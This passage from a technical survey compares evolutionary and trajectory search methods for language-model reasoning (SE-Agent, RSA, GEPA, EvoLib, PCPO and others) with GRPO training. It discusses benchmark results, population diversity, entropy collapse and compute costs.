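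Much of the evolutionary search's lead over independent attempts comes from the written comments rather than from evolution. On TravelPlanner, a version that lacked the critic, the comments and two smaller aids succeeded only 46.1% of the time, less often than independent attempts. Adding the comments to a version that already had the critic raised success from 76.1% to 91.1%. The comments can also reveal TravelPlanner rules that the question doesn't state, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice.

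### SE-Agent: search with a partial scorer

*SE-Agent* (August 2025) applies trajectory search to fixing software bugs. Hidden tests check whether a fix works, and few tasks have such a good checker. A trajectory here is everything the agent did, including the files it opened, the commands it ran and the edits it made.

The agent first makes five attempts, each with different planning instructions. It then reviews and revises them, which brings the pool to ten attempts. Next it combines attempts by joining good parts of different ones, using lessons from strong ones to improve weak ones, or writing a new one from an overview of the whole pool. Finally, it removes redundant work and selects the final attempt.

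The scorer takes a weighted sum of how complete the task looks, how sound the reasoning is, and how efficient the attempt was. To assess completion, simple rules check that the agent produced a non-empty patch, made enough edits and finished in a reasonable number of steps. A language model also judges the solution. The search keeps the highest-scoring trajectories and some that differ from them.

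The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. SWE-Agent is the ordinary agent that SE-Agent builds on, and SWE-Search explores a tree of possible actions.

| Model | SWE-Agent | SWE-Agent, any of five attempts | SWE-Search | SE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.6% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.8% | 20.6% | 23.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.4% | 17.8% | 21.8% | 32.6% |
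| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 25.4% | 32.6% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.6% | 43.2% | 47.4% | 61.2% |

With every model, SE-Agent's single answer succeeded more often than five attempts by SWE-Agent, where any one success counted. So SE-Agent can't just be choosing the best of five ordinary attempts, although it does make at least twice that many. With the newer Claude 4 Sonnet and a newer version of SWE-Agent, SE-Agent raised the success rate from 66.6% to 80.0%.

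The four extra attempts added only two to four points for SWE-Agent, which supports the paper's argument that repeated attempts tend to be alike. In one bug from the scikit-learn library, the program crashed in one file because code in another file didn't store a value. The ordinary attempts all edited the file where the crash occurred, while SE-Agent found the other file and added the missing line.

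### Recursive Self-Aggregation: search without a scorer

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, removed the scorer altogether. Their method, RSA, has three steps:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to the question.
2. For each of the 16 places in the next population, the search draws four different solutions at random. The model reads the question and these four, then writes an improved solution.
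3. The search repeats this for ten rounds and returns a random member of the last population.

Each solution goes into four of the 16 groups on average, and has a 1% chance of being left out of all of them. After two rounds of combining, one text can draw on all 16 originals, although the model never reads more than four at once.

The method depends on the model recognising good reasoning. Suppose four of the 16 solutions are correct. A random group of four then contains at least one correct solution 73% of the time. If the model produces a correct answer from 60% of those groups and from none of the others, the share of correct solutions rises from 25% to 44% in one round. If it copied one of the four solutions in each group at random, the share would stay at 25% on average.

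Combining candidates can also reuse good parts of failed attempts. When the model had to add up the divisors of 9! that end in 1, only one of four candidates included the observation that even divisors can't end in 1. The combined solution used that observation, which left far fewer divisors to check, and arranged them in a table that none of the candidates contained.

The main experiments used a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. HMMT is another mathematics competition, Reasoning Gym is a collection of generated puzzles, and SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

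| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | Reasoning Gym games | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 53.9% | 41.9% |
| One solution revised over ten steps | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Most common of 160 answers | 68.3% | 35.0% | – | 65.2% | 48.2% |
| RSA | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 69.0% | 47.4% |

Voting and RSA each had a budget of about 160 responses, while the revised solution had about a sixteenth of that. RSA clearly beat voting on HMMT, led it by about one and a half problems out of 30 on AIME, and trailed it slightly on SuperGPQA. A later version of the paper adds ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, where RSA raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8% to 59.3%. That was better than Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, at about a tenth of the cost.

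RSA mostly makes the model more reliable on questions that some of its first 16 attempts solve. Venkatraman and colleagues tracked pass@N, which is pass@k with the whole population as the sample. It stayed roughly level on the two mathematics sets and fell by 6–8% on LiveCodeBench, while the accuracy of individual members rose towards it. If the model often built a correct solution out of 16 wrong ones, pass@N should have risen. GRPO often has a similar effect on coverage, but RSA's losses don't carry over to the next question because the model's weights don't change.

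*Test-time Recursive Thinking* (Zhuang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tries to widen the search instead. In its method, TRT, the model writes a different strategy for each attempt, picks the best attempt, and adds what went wrong in the others to a running list of things to avoid. On 203 hard LiveCodeBench problems, the share with at least one correct solution was 2 to 7 percentage points higher with TRT than with the same number of independent attempts.

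TRT also scored higher than RSA, 73.9% to 70.4% with OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.9% to 69.7% with o3. Both methods made two attempts per round for eight rounds. This favors TRT, because RSA has little to combine when its population is two. TRT could also run tests that the model had written. Without them, it scored 66.5% with o4-mini and 61.6% with o3, below RSA in both cases. On AIME 2025, two large open models using TRT answered all 30 problems correctly after 64 rounds with voting.

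### GEPA: evolving the prompt

GEPA is a close relative that evolves instructions instead of solutions. It reads the trajectories that a prompt produces, and the result is a better prompt for a whole class of questions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on three training problems.
2. Show a language model the prompt, the trajectories, the scores and any written feedback, and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a better prompt.
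3. Run the new prompt on the same three problems. Discard it unless its score improves.
4. If it does improve, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

The method is named after the Pareto front, which it uses to pick parents. A prompt can become a parent if it has the best score on at least one validation problem and no other candidate does at least as well on every problem and better on one or more. Its chance of selection is proportional to the number of problems on which it is best. If one prompt leads on three problems and another on a fourth, the search picks the first 75% of the time and the second 25%, however low the second's average score is. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score.

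Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, using benchmarks that test different skills. HotpotQA and HoVer require finding several Wikipedia articles, IFBench tests how well a model follows exact instructions, and PUPA tests whether a system can get help from an outside model without revealing private information. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
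|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

They report that GEPA scored six percentage points higher than GRPO on average, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The factor of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GRPO finished that task below the untrained model, so GEPA needed only a low score to beat it. Over whole runs, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO on average.

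The six-point lead also comes mostly from the two retrieval tasks. GRPO was ahead by almost three points on average on the two mathematics tasks, which are the closest to the reasoning problems it usually trains on. Its six-point lead on AIME is about two of the 30 problems, so neither method clearly won in mathematics.

A more serious problem is that the two methods received different information. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA's leads are largest, its written feedback listed the documents the system still had to find, while GRPO got only a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also warns that richer feedback may explain such results, whether the method changes prompts or weights. It cites a later study in which a simpler form of prompt search was competitive and GRPO did better on some tasks. Running GEPA with scores alone would show how much the feedback matters.

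The GRPO baseline may also have been weak. Its score on HotpotQA improved by only one point after 24,000 rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues tuned three settings by hand and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their settings include none of the main fixes for entropy collapse. They also accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. If the run's 500 steps are counted the same way, GRPO updated the weights only 25 times.

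Some of the evidence favours GEPA. On a shortened version of HoVer, its lead over GRPO was about as large when GRPO trained all the weights. GEPA also saves more computation than the rollout counts suggest, because GRPO has to backpropagate through each response. GEPA works on models whose weights are not public, and it raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score on the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts evolved on Qwen3-8B still raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by nine points when Agrawal and colleagues moved them to that model.

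The comparison therefore mainly supports the claim that rewriting prompts can beat a modest GRPO run with at most 150 training examples and informative written feedback, especially on tasks where a model mostly needs to know what to look for. It is weak evidence that evolutionary search is better than gradient-based training at improving mathematical reasoning.

Newer results confirm that GEPA can help in mathematics, but not always through better reasoning. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (October 2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8% and cut its average response time by 30%. Part of the gain came from instructions about answer format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. GEPA can also run alongside GRPO, as in *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), which updates a population of prompts after every six steps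 of reinforcement learning.

### How a population becomes uniform

A search is said to "converge" when its best score stops improving or when its candidates become alike. The best score can stop improving while the candidates still differ, and neither kind of convergence means that the search has found the best answer. In *P^2O* (2026), the score of GEPA's best prompt rose in steps until about the eighth iteration and then stayed level. The paper describes this as convergence to a nearly optimal prompt, but a search stuck on a mediocre prompt would produce the same curve.

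With fixed weights, the model's next-token distribution for a given prompt can't change, so policy entropy in the earlier sense can't collapse. But each round of trajectory search puts new candidates into the prompt, and if those candidates are similar to each other, the model's outputs will probably be similar too.

Selection alone can produce this uniformity very quickly. Suppose a population has 16 different texts, one of which is the best. To fill each place in the next round, the search draws two texts at random, with repeats allowed, and copies the better one. The best text misses a place only if neither draw picks it. If it holds a share $p$ of the places, its expected share in the next round is

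$$p'=1-(1-p)^2$$

Ignoring random fluctuations, its share after $t$ rounds is $1-(15/16)^{2^t}$.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best text | 6% | 12% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 87% | 98% |

Over these six rounds, the entropy of the population falls from 2.77 nats to 0.08. The weights haven't changed, but 15 of the 16 original ideas are almost gone. That is harmless if the remaining idea is correct, but if the scorer rated a wrong answer highest, the search has discarded the alternatives it would need to correct the mistake.

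Chance also matters with only 16 places. The best text has a 13% chance of getting no place in the first round, which is why many evolutionary algorithms always keep a copy of it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) proves that repeatedly replacing a finite population with samples of itself lowers its expected diversity. In the example, six rounds of random copying without selection would lower the chance that two randomly chosen places hold different texts from 94% to 64%. With selection, it falls to 3%.

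Adding new texts slows the takeover. If new texts fill one-sixth of the places in each round, and none is as good as the best text, the best text's share levels off at 80%. Mind Evolution also starts one conversation in six from scratch, but its other conversations revise their parents instead of copying them, which adds further variety. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that diversity can rise as well as fall when a fixed model repeatedly rewrites text.

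Venkatraman and colleagues used text embeddings to measure the average distance between RSA's solutions to AIME problems. The distance rose sharply after the first round of combining and then fell steadily. They call the measure imperfect, and the early rise may reflect new wording more than new ideas.

### Keeping the population varied

The simplest way to preserve variety is to use a larger population. After ten rounds of RSA, populations of 16 were more varied than populations of four, and combining two solutions at a time preserved more variety than combining four. But more variety didn't always improve accuracy. Combining only two solutions at a time spread good reasoning more slowly and gave lower accuracy, and increasing the population to 32 slightly reduced accuracy on two of the tasks. A large population needs more rounds, or more solutions combined at a time, for good reasoning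 to spread.

In TRT, by contrast, performance levelled off at about the same point with two, four or eight attempts per round. Its strategies are designed to make the attempts differ, which may reduce the need for a large population.

Splitting the population into islands helps by delaying the point at which one text takes over. A text that dominates one island can reach the others only through migration, so candidates on the other islands have time to improve. On trip-planning problems with ten cities, Mind Evolution solved 87.5% with four islands and 77.4% with a single population, using up to 800 candidates each. Choosing dissimilar plans when refilling an island also raised success on TravelPlanner from 91.1% to 95.6%.

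GEPA's Pareto selection rule had a similarly large effect. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with a greedy rule that always revises the prompt with the highest average score. Over four tasks, the Pareto rule improved on the original prompts by 12.4 points and the greedy rule by 6.1. With the greedy rule, one run found a single better prompt and used the rest of its budget on failed attempts to improve it.

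These devices don't make a search reliable. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve*, studied systems that evolve formulas and program code. They ran each experiment ten times, with 1,000 iterations per run, on the task of recovering a physical equation from data. For three existing systems, the worst run's error was about 850 to 1,900 times the best run's. A run that made no early progress usually stayed stuck. Yan and colleagues suggest that the prompt fills up with records of failed attempts, and the model keeps proposing variations on them.

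Their remedy, PACEvolve, removes unpromising ideas from that record, returns to an earlier state when progress stalls, and exchanges ideas between two subpopulations. Its average, best and worst runs all beat those of the other systems, but its worst run's error was more than 3,000 times its best run's, a wider spread than any of the other systems had. Formulas and code may behave differently from reasoning texts, since a small edit to a formula can change its error enormously.

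### Stability compared with GRPO

No one appears to have published a direct test of whether trajectory search is more stable than GRPO. Ba and colleagues, among others, have compared GRPO with evolution strategies, but studies of trajectory search mostly compare it with other ways of using computation on a question. The GEPA comparison measures final scores, and the October 2026 study of GEPA states that its result doesn't establish run-to-run stability. None of the studies here used the strongest models available in late 2026.

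The best available figures come from RSA, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points across four random seeds on five benchmarks. These results are fairly consistent, but averaging over many questions hides variation on individual ones. Accuracy rose with more rounds on nearly every task, though on one set of puzzles it started to decline after five rounds.

Trajectory search has one clear advantage over GRPO. Because it doesn't change the model, a failed search gives only one bad answer, while a GRPO collapse damages the model for every later question. GEPA falls in between, because a bad prompt affects every question that uses it, but restoring the old prompt undoes the damage. When Agrawal and colleagues added a step that merges prompts, Qwen3-8B scored 28.2 on IFBench, down from 36.9 with the original prompt.

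A fixed model can also carry problems from its earlier training into the search. In *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), both GRPO and DAPO made a model's responses substantially less varied, so a search would start from a more uniform population. Venkatraman and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B perform worse with RSA on four of five benchmarks.

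They blame a mismatch between training and use, since the model had been trained to solve problems but not to combine solutions. A version trained with half its prompts asking it to combine solutions beat the ordinarily trained model on all five benchmarks and the original model on four. Both trained versions went through the same amount of reinforcement learning, so lost variety is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Measuring the variety of their first 16 solutions would show whether lost variety played any part.

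## What trajectory search gives up, and attempts to put its results into the weights

Because trajectory search does not change the weights, the model learns nothing from it. If a search solves a problem after 160 attempts, a nearly identical problem the next day needs another search. Researchers have tried to keep more of what a search finds, either by storing lessons as text for the model to read later or by training the model on the results. The second approach requires gradient updates again, which bring back some of their problems.

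### What each question costs

In the comparison with GEPA, GRPO used 24,000 responses for training. A search with ten rounds of 16 candidates uses 160 responses per question. If every response takes the same compute, the search has used as much compute as the training after 150 questions. Including the one answer per question that the trained model still has to write changes this figure by less than 1%.

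Some responses take more computation than others, though. Ba and colleagues estimate that a GRPO training response takes about four times as much as a plain one. In a search like RSA, the model also reads four earlier solutions before writing each response after the first round. Xu, Sordoni and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library*, weight writing a token four times as heavily as reading one, in line with typical prices. By that weighting, reading four solutions is equivalent to writing one. The table adds these corrections in turn, measuring computation in plain responses.

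| Assumption | Training, once | Search, per question | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses cost the same | 24,000 | 160 | 150 questions |
| Training responses cost four times as much | 96,000 | 160 | 600 |
| Searches also read earlier solutions | 96,000 | 304 | 316 |
| Search responses are also twice as long | 96,000 | 608 | 158 |

A training run of 24,000 responses is small. One round in Cui and colleagues' survey sampled 4,096, so 200 such rounds would move the first row's break-even point to about 5,100 questions. Failed runs and tuning add to the total, and a developer who needs four runs to get a stable one uses four times as much compute. Training still takes less compute overall for a model that answers the same kind of question millions of times, provided it works about as well as search. Search makes more sense for a few hard questions.

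### Judging answers and reaching new ones

GRPO needs a verifier only during training, when developers can choose problems with known answers. A search has to judge candidates at inference time, when the correct answer isn't known. Mind Evolution uses a program to judge them, while RSA relies on the model's own judgement.

That judgement can be poor. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o, now an old model, write its own tests for programming problems from BigCodeBench. Only 44% of the programs that passed were correct, and the tests rejected 77% of all correct programs.

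Search also can't produce anything the model has almost no chance of writing. Revision can reach answers that single attempts miss, but the model still has to write every revision. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025), a study using the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, notes that search results typically improve with the logarithm of computation, so each doubling of computation adds about the same gain. It also describes the model's abilities as the ultimate limit, which its method gets past by repeatedly improving the model as well as searching with it.

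### Stores of reusable lessons

EvoLib, which Xu and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced in May 2026, lets one question help another without changing the weights. It keeps a library of skills, such as a useful function or a solved sub-problem, and insights, such as a common mistake and how to avoid it. For each question, the model:

1. reads up to ten skills and ten insights from the library;
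2. writes several solutions and scores them itself, using its own tests for code and mainly majority voting for mathematics;
3. extracts new skills and insights from the best solution, and merges them with similar entries.

EvoLib favours entries associated with high scores. Suppose three attempts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, for an average of 0.6. A new skill from the best attempt gets a credit of ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41. If the first two attempts read an older entry and the third didn't, that entry gets a credit of ln(0.75/0.3) = 0.92, which compares the average scores with and without it. EvoLib averages this second kind of credit over many questions, so one lucky result has little lasting effect.

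The table compares methods with the same token budget, and the results are averaged over three runs. The model was o4-mini for HMMT and LiveCodeBench, and GPT-4o for BigCodeBench. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a single page of notes that the model rewrites.

| Method | HMMT | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 57.0% | 29.7% | 58.8% |
| Best of many attempts, self-scored | 74.2% | 37.2% | 67.5% |
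| RSA | 67.2% | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 66.7% | 35.8% | 65.0% |
| EvoLib | 77.4% | 40.8% | 70.0% |

Making many attempts and picking one accounts for 68% to 84% of EvoLib's gain over a single attempt. The rest seems to come from lessons shared across questions, at least on BigCodeBench, where a version with a separate library for each question did worse, especially with larger budgets. But in these tests EvoLib went through the same questions repeatedly, which is easier than helping with new ones.

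Xu and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which an agent gets a stream of tasks and one attempt at each. EvoLib raised the success rate from 62.8% to 72.8% on symbolic planning puzzles and from 53.3% to 57.4% on simulated science experiments, though the latter result wasn't significantly better than the next-best method's. The model judged its own success almost perfectly on the puzzles, but only 30% of the attempts it accepted on the experiments had succeeded, which may explain the smaller gain. Storing whole past attempts instead of lessons lowered the success rate on the puzzles to 39.4%.

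A library can recover some of what search discards, and people can read, edit or delete its entries. But answering a question still takes many model calls; EvoLib made about 26 per question on HMMT and 152 on BigCodeBench.

### Training on what a search finds

*CoT-Evo* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses evolutionary search to write training data. For each science question, it starts with six chains of reasoning written by several large models. A correct answer earns one point, and suitable length and accurate use of knowledge together add at most 0.8, so a correct chain always outranks a wrong one.

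To choose parents, the search measures how far each chain is from its two nearest neighbours in an embedding space, and how much better it scores than they do. It keeps chains that no other chain matches or beats on both measures. A model then revises the chosen parents, or repairs wrong ones with ideas from other chains. After five rounds, each question has up to 21 chains, and a smaller model trains on the best one.

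Trained on this data, Qwen3-8B put 54.4% of laboratory protocols in the right order, compared with 37.1% before training and 36.9% after training on the best of 21 independent attempts. The comparison somewhat favors CoT-Evo, because its repair step and one of its kinds of revision show the model the correct answer, and it also derives background knowledge from that answer. Some of the gain may come from those hints rather than from evolution.

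In *Iterative RandOpt* (July 2026), RandOpt's developers, Gan and Isola, also turned its single round of selection into a training loop. Each round, they make noisy copies of a model, keep the best ones, and train the original model on reasoning those copies write. The next round starts from the trained model. After four rounds, OLMo-3-7B scored 92.87% on GSM8K, while ES levelled off just below 89% with the same amount of computation. Gan and Isola say the method also beat PPO and GRPO but give no scores for either.

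This loop still uses gradients. Gan and Isola describe the training step as a policy-gradient update, with a reward of 1 for text from a selected copy and 0 for text from a rejected one. This update resembles the run in which Jin and colleagues trained only on non-negative advantages and entropy collapsed. It might preserve more entropy, though, because the student imitates copies that can disagree. If two copies are each certain of a different next token, each has zero entropy at that position, but a student that imitates both equally has 0.69 nats. The post doesn't report entropy, so whether this happens in practice is unknown.

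### When search with a fixed model gets stuck

The clearest case for changing the weights comes from *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (Lu, Xue and colleagues, September 2026), which asked Qwen3-8B to write learning-rate schedules for DREAMPlace, a program that arranges the parts of a computer chip. The aim was to keep the wiring short. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, two evolutionary systems that keep the model's weights fixed, did worse on average than simply sampling the same model.

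They attribute this to the search repeatedly putting the model's flawed programs back into its prompt as examples. In one run, the model wrote that a falling wirelength meant the design was getting worse. It also kept shrinking the learning rate when the chip was too crowded, until the program could hardly move anything.

The PCPO method keeps a population of programs and removes near-duplicates unless they are clearly better. It makes a GRPO update on new programs at every step. At every other step, it also trains on four stored programs for each chip, chosen for high scores and for differing from what the model currently writes. All four get positive advantages, from 1.6 for the best down to 0.4.

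In one comparison, each method had 64 attempts per chip. The table gives the average reduction in wirelength on four chips, relative to DREAMPlace with settings chosen by people. The averages are calculated from the published results.

| Method | Weights | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | fixed | 1.3% |
| ShinkaEvolve | fixed | 1.2% |
| Written guidance from PCPO's training logs | fixed | 1.4% |
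| ThetaEvolve | trained during the search | 1.0% |
| GRPO | trained | 1.7% |
| PCPO | trained | 2.3% |

For the third row, the much stronger model GPT-6 Astra read PCPO's logs and wrote down the lessons it found, and Qwen3-8B used that text as guidance. The guidance recovered only part of the gain, which suggests that some lessons are hard to pass on through a prompt, at least to a small model. Training wasn't enough by itself either, since ThetaEvolve, which combines evolutionary search with reinforcement learning, did no better than the fixed-model searches.

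PCPO's training carried over to new problems. After training on four chips, it shortened the wiring on 12 others by 1.3% on average, compared with 1.6% for GPT-5.5. It also used about a quarter of the tokens that the evolutionary systems needed for 16 attempts. But the table omits 64 independent attempts by the untrained model, which would be an obvious comparison. On one chip where Lu and colleagues do show the best of 64 such attempts, the wirelength was 87.26 million units, almost the same as PCPO's average of 87.23 million.

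A model can also train separately on each question's candidates. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fits a small set of added weights to eight solutions, then has the model answer from the question alone. When all eight solutions were wrong, Qwen3-4B solved 69.5% of AIME 2025 problems this way, compared with at most 32.9% when it read the solutions in its prompt. With no solutions and a long thinking budget, the same model scored 71.7%. Training on wrong solutions therefore mostly avoided the harm they did in the prompt. When up to three of the eight were correct, the method beat long thinking by about ten points on average across ten benchmarks. The method starts afresh for each question, so every question needs its own candidates and backpropagation.

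### Instability returns with the gradients

PACEvolve++, the successor to PACEvolve, trains a small model during the search. This "advisor" proposes ideas, the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro turns them into code, and a program scores the result. Yan and colleagues used PACEvolve++ to spread work across the chips that run a mixture-of-experts model, to recommend videos, and to predict the effects of protein mutations. They kept the search the same and changed the training objective.

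With a GRPO-style objective, the size of the gradient spiked late in training, exceeding 2 several times and 4 once. With PACEvolve++'s own objective, it stayed near 1. Yan and colleagues attribute the spikes to shrinking differences between candidates, since most candidates late in a search are small variations on the same good program. If half of a group scores 3.000 and the other half 3.001, GRPO's advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 3 and 4. If the scorer is only accurate to 0.001, noise then affects training as strongly as a real difference would.

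This probably contributes but can't be the whole explanation. PACEvolve++ rescales its advantages in the same way, and the limit that Yan and colleagues prove on the size of those advantages also holds for GRPO's. One difference is that PACEvolve++ skips an update when the scores are practically identical. Another is that it gradually changes what earns credit, from beating the group's average to improving on the best of several candidates.

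That second kind of credit, called Max@k, credits a candidate with the amount by which it raises the best score in a random subset of $k$ candidates. With scores of 1, 2 and 5 and $k$ = 2, the top candidate raises the best score by 4 in one pair and 3 in another, so its average credit over all three pairs is 2.33. The middle candidate gets 0.33 and the lowest gets nothing. Using Max@k from the start had a different drawback. Entropy fell almost steadily from about 1.0 to below 0.4, which Yan and colleagues interpret as the advisor settling on a few ideas too early.

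The effect on results was modest. The table shows scores, calculated from the published components, for the best candidates with an 8-billion-parameter advisor. The entropic objective concentrates training on exceptional candidates.

| Objective | Balancing work | Recommending videos | Protein mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO-style | 0.267 | 0.122 | 0.618 |
| Max@k | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.622 |
| Entropic | 0.247 | 0.118 | 0.617 |
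| PACEvolve++ | 0.273 | 0.127 | 0.649 |

Runs with the first two objectives still found good candidates despite the spikes and the loss of entropy, and the table alone shows no sign of a training collapse. The entropic objective was the least stable, and training with it collapsed quickly on the video task. Yan and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat any of the runs, so the smaller differences could be chance. They also ran the search without training, and on the balancing task it reached a similar near-optimal result in twice as many steps.

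Rewarding the best of several attempts doesn't always lower entropy. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), training on pass@k for puzzles kept entropy fairly high, and after step 200 it rose. The reward may explain the difference. If a model solves a puzzle with probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k by

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

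times as much. With $k$ = 4, this factor is 2.9 at a success rate of 10% but only 0.004 at 90%. The pressure to become more certain therefore almost disappears once the model usually succeeds. A score that can always go a little higher has no such stopping point.

### Whether varied training data protects entropy

A search can keep its candidates varied and still produce training data with little variety. In CoT-Evo, choosing parents for novelty led to better models after training than always choosing the highest-scoring parents, an approach that stopped improving after a few rounds. But CoT-Evo keeps only one chain per question for the training data. Suppose a search finds three correct methods and the model would use them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, so the entropy of that choice is 1.03 nats. A model that perfectly imitates only the best chain has zero entropy on that question, although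 it may still learn different methods from different questions. Feng and colleagues don't report entropy or coverage after training.

PCPO does train on several varied programs, and its results are the best evidence that this helps. Lu and colleagues compared it with replaying only the highest-scoring programs and with replaying random ones. They ranked the three methods on each chip by the best of 16 attempts.

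| Stored programs used for training | Average rank, first eight chips | Average rank, other eight chips |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring (RePO) | 2.13 | 2.63 |
| Random | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| High-scoring and varied (PCPO) | 1.13 | 1.13 |

PCPO's advantage over RePO may not come from variety, because the two algorithms differ in other ways and RePO's random replay selects for neither quality nor variety. Removing only the variety term from PCPO would be a cleaner test. Lu and colleagues also don't report entropy, and their objective included a small entropy bonus and a KL penalty, which could have kept entropy from falling.

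Solutions from outside the model can also widen coverage. In *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B's pass@32 after ordinary reinforcement learning was no higher than the original model's, while two methods that trained on expert solutions raised it. The paper argues that too much imitation limited those gains. Its own method, which leaves the model more room to explore, raised pass@32 by 9.2% on average. The expert solutions came from outside the model rather than a search, so they could contain steps the model would almost never write.

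The training method may matter as much as the choice of examples. In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary supervised training on expert solutions often makes a model overconfident and its responses less varied, leaving later reinforcement learning with less to explore. An entropy bonus tended to flatten the model's probabilities without making its exploration more useful. They instead trained the model partly to match a higher-temperature version of itself, allowing more variation at reasoning steps than at facts. This added an average of 5.0 points after reinforcement learning. CoT-Evo's training step is also supervised, so it could use the same method. Keeping several correct chains per question would also preserve more of the variety its search finds.
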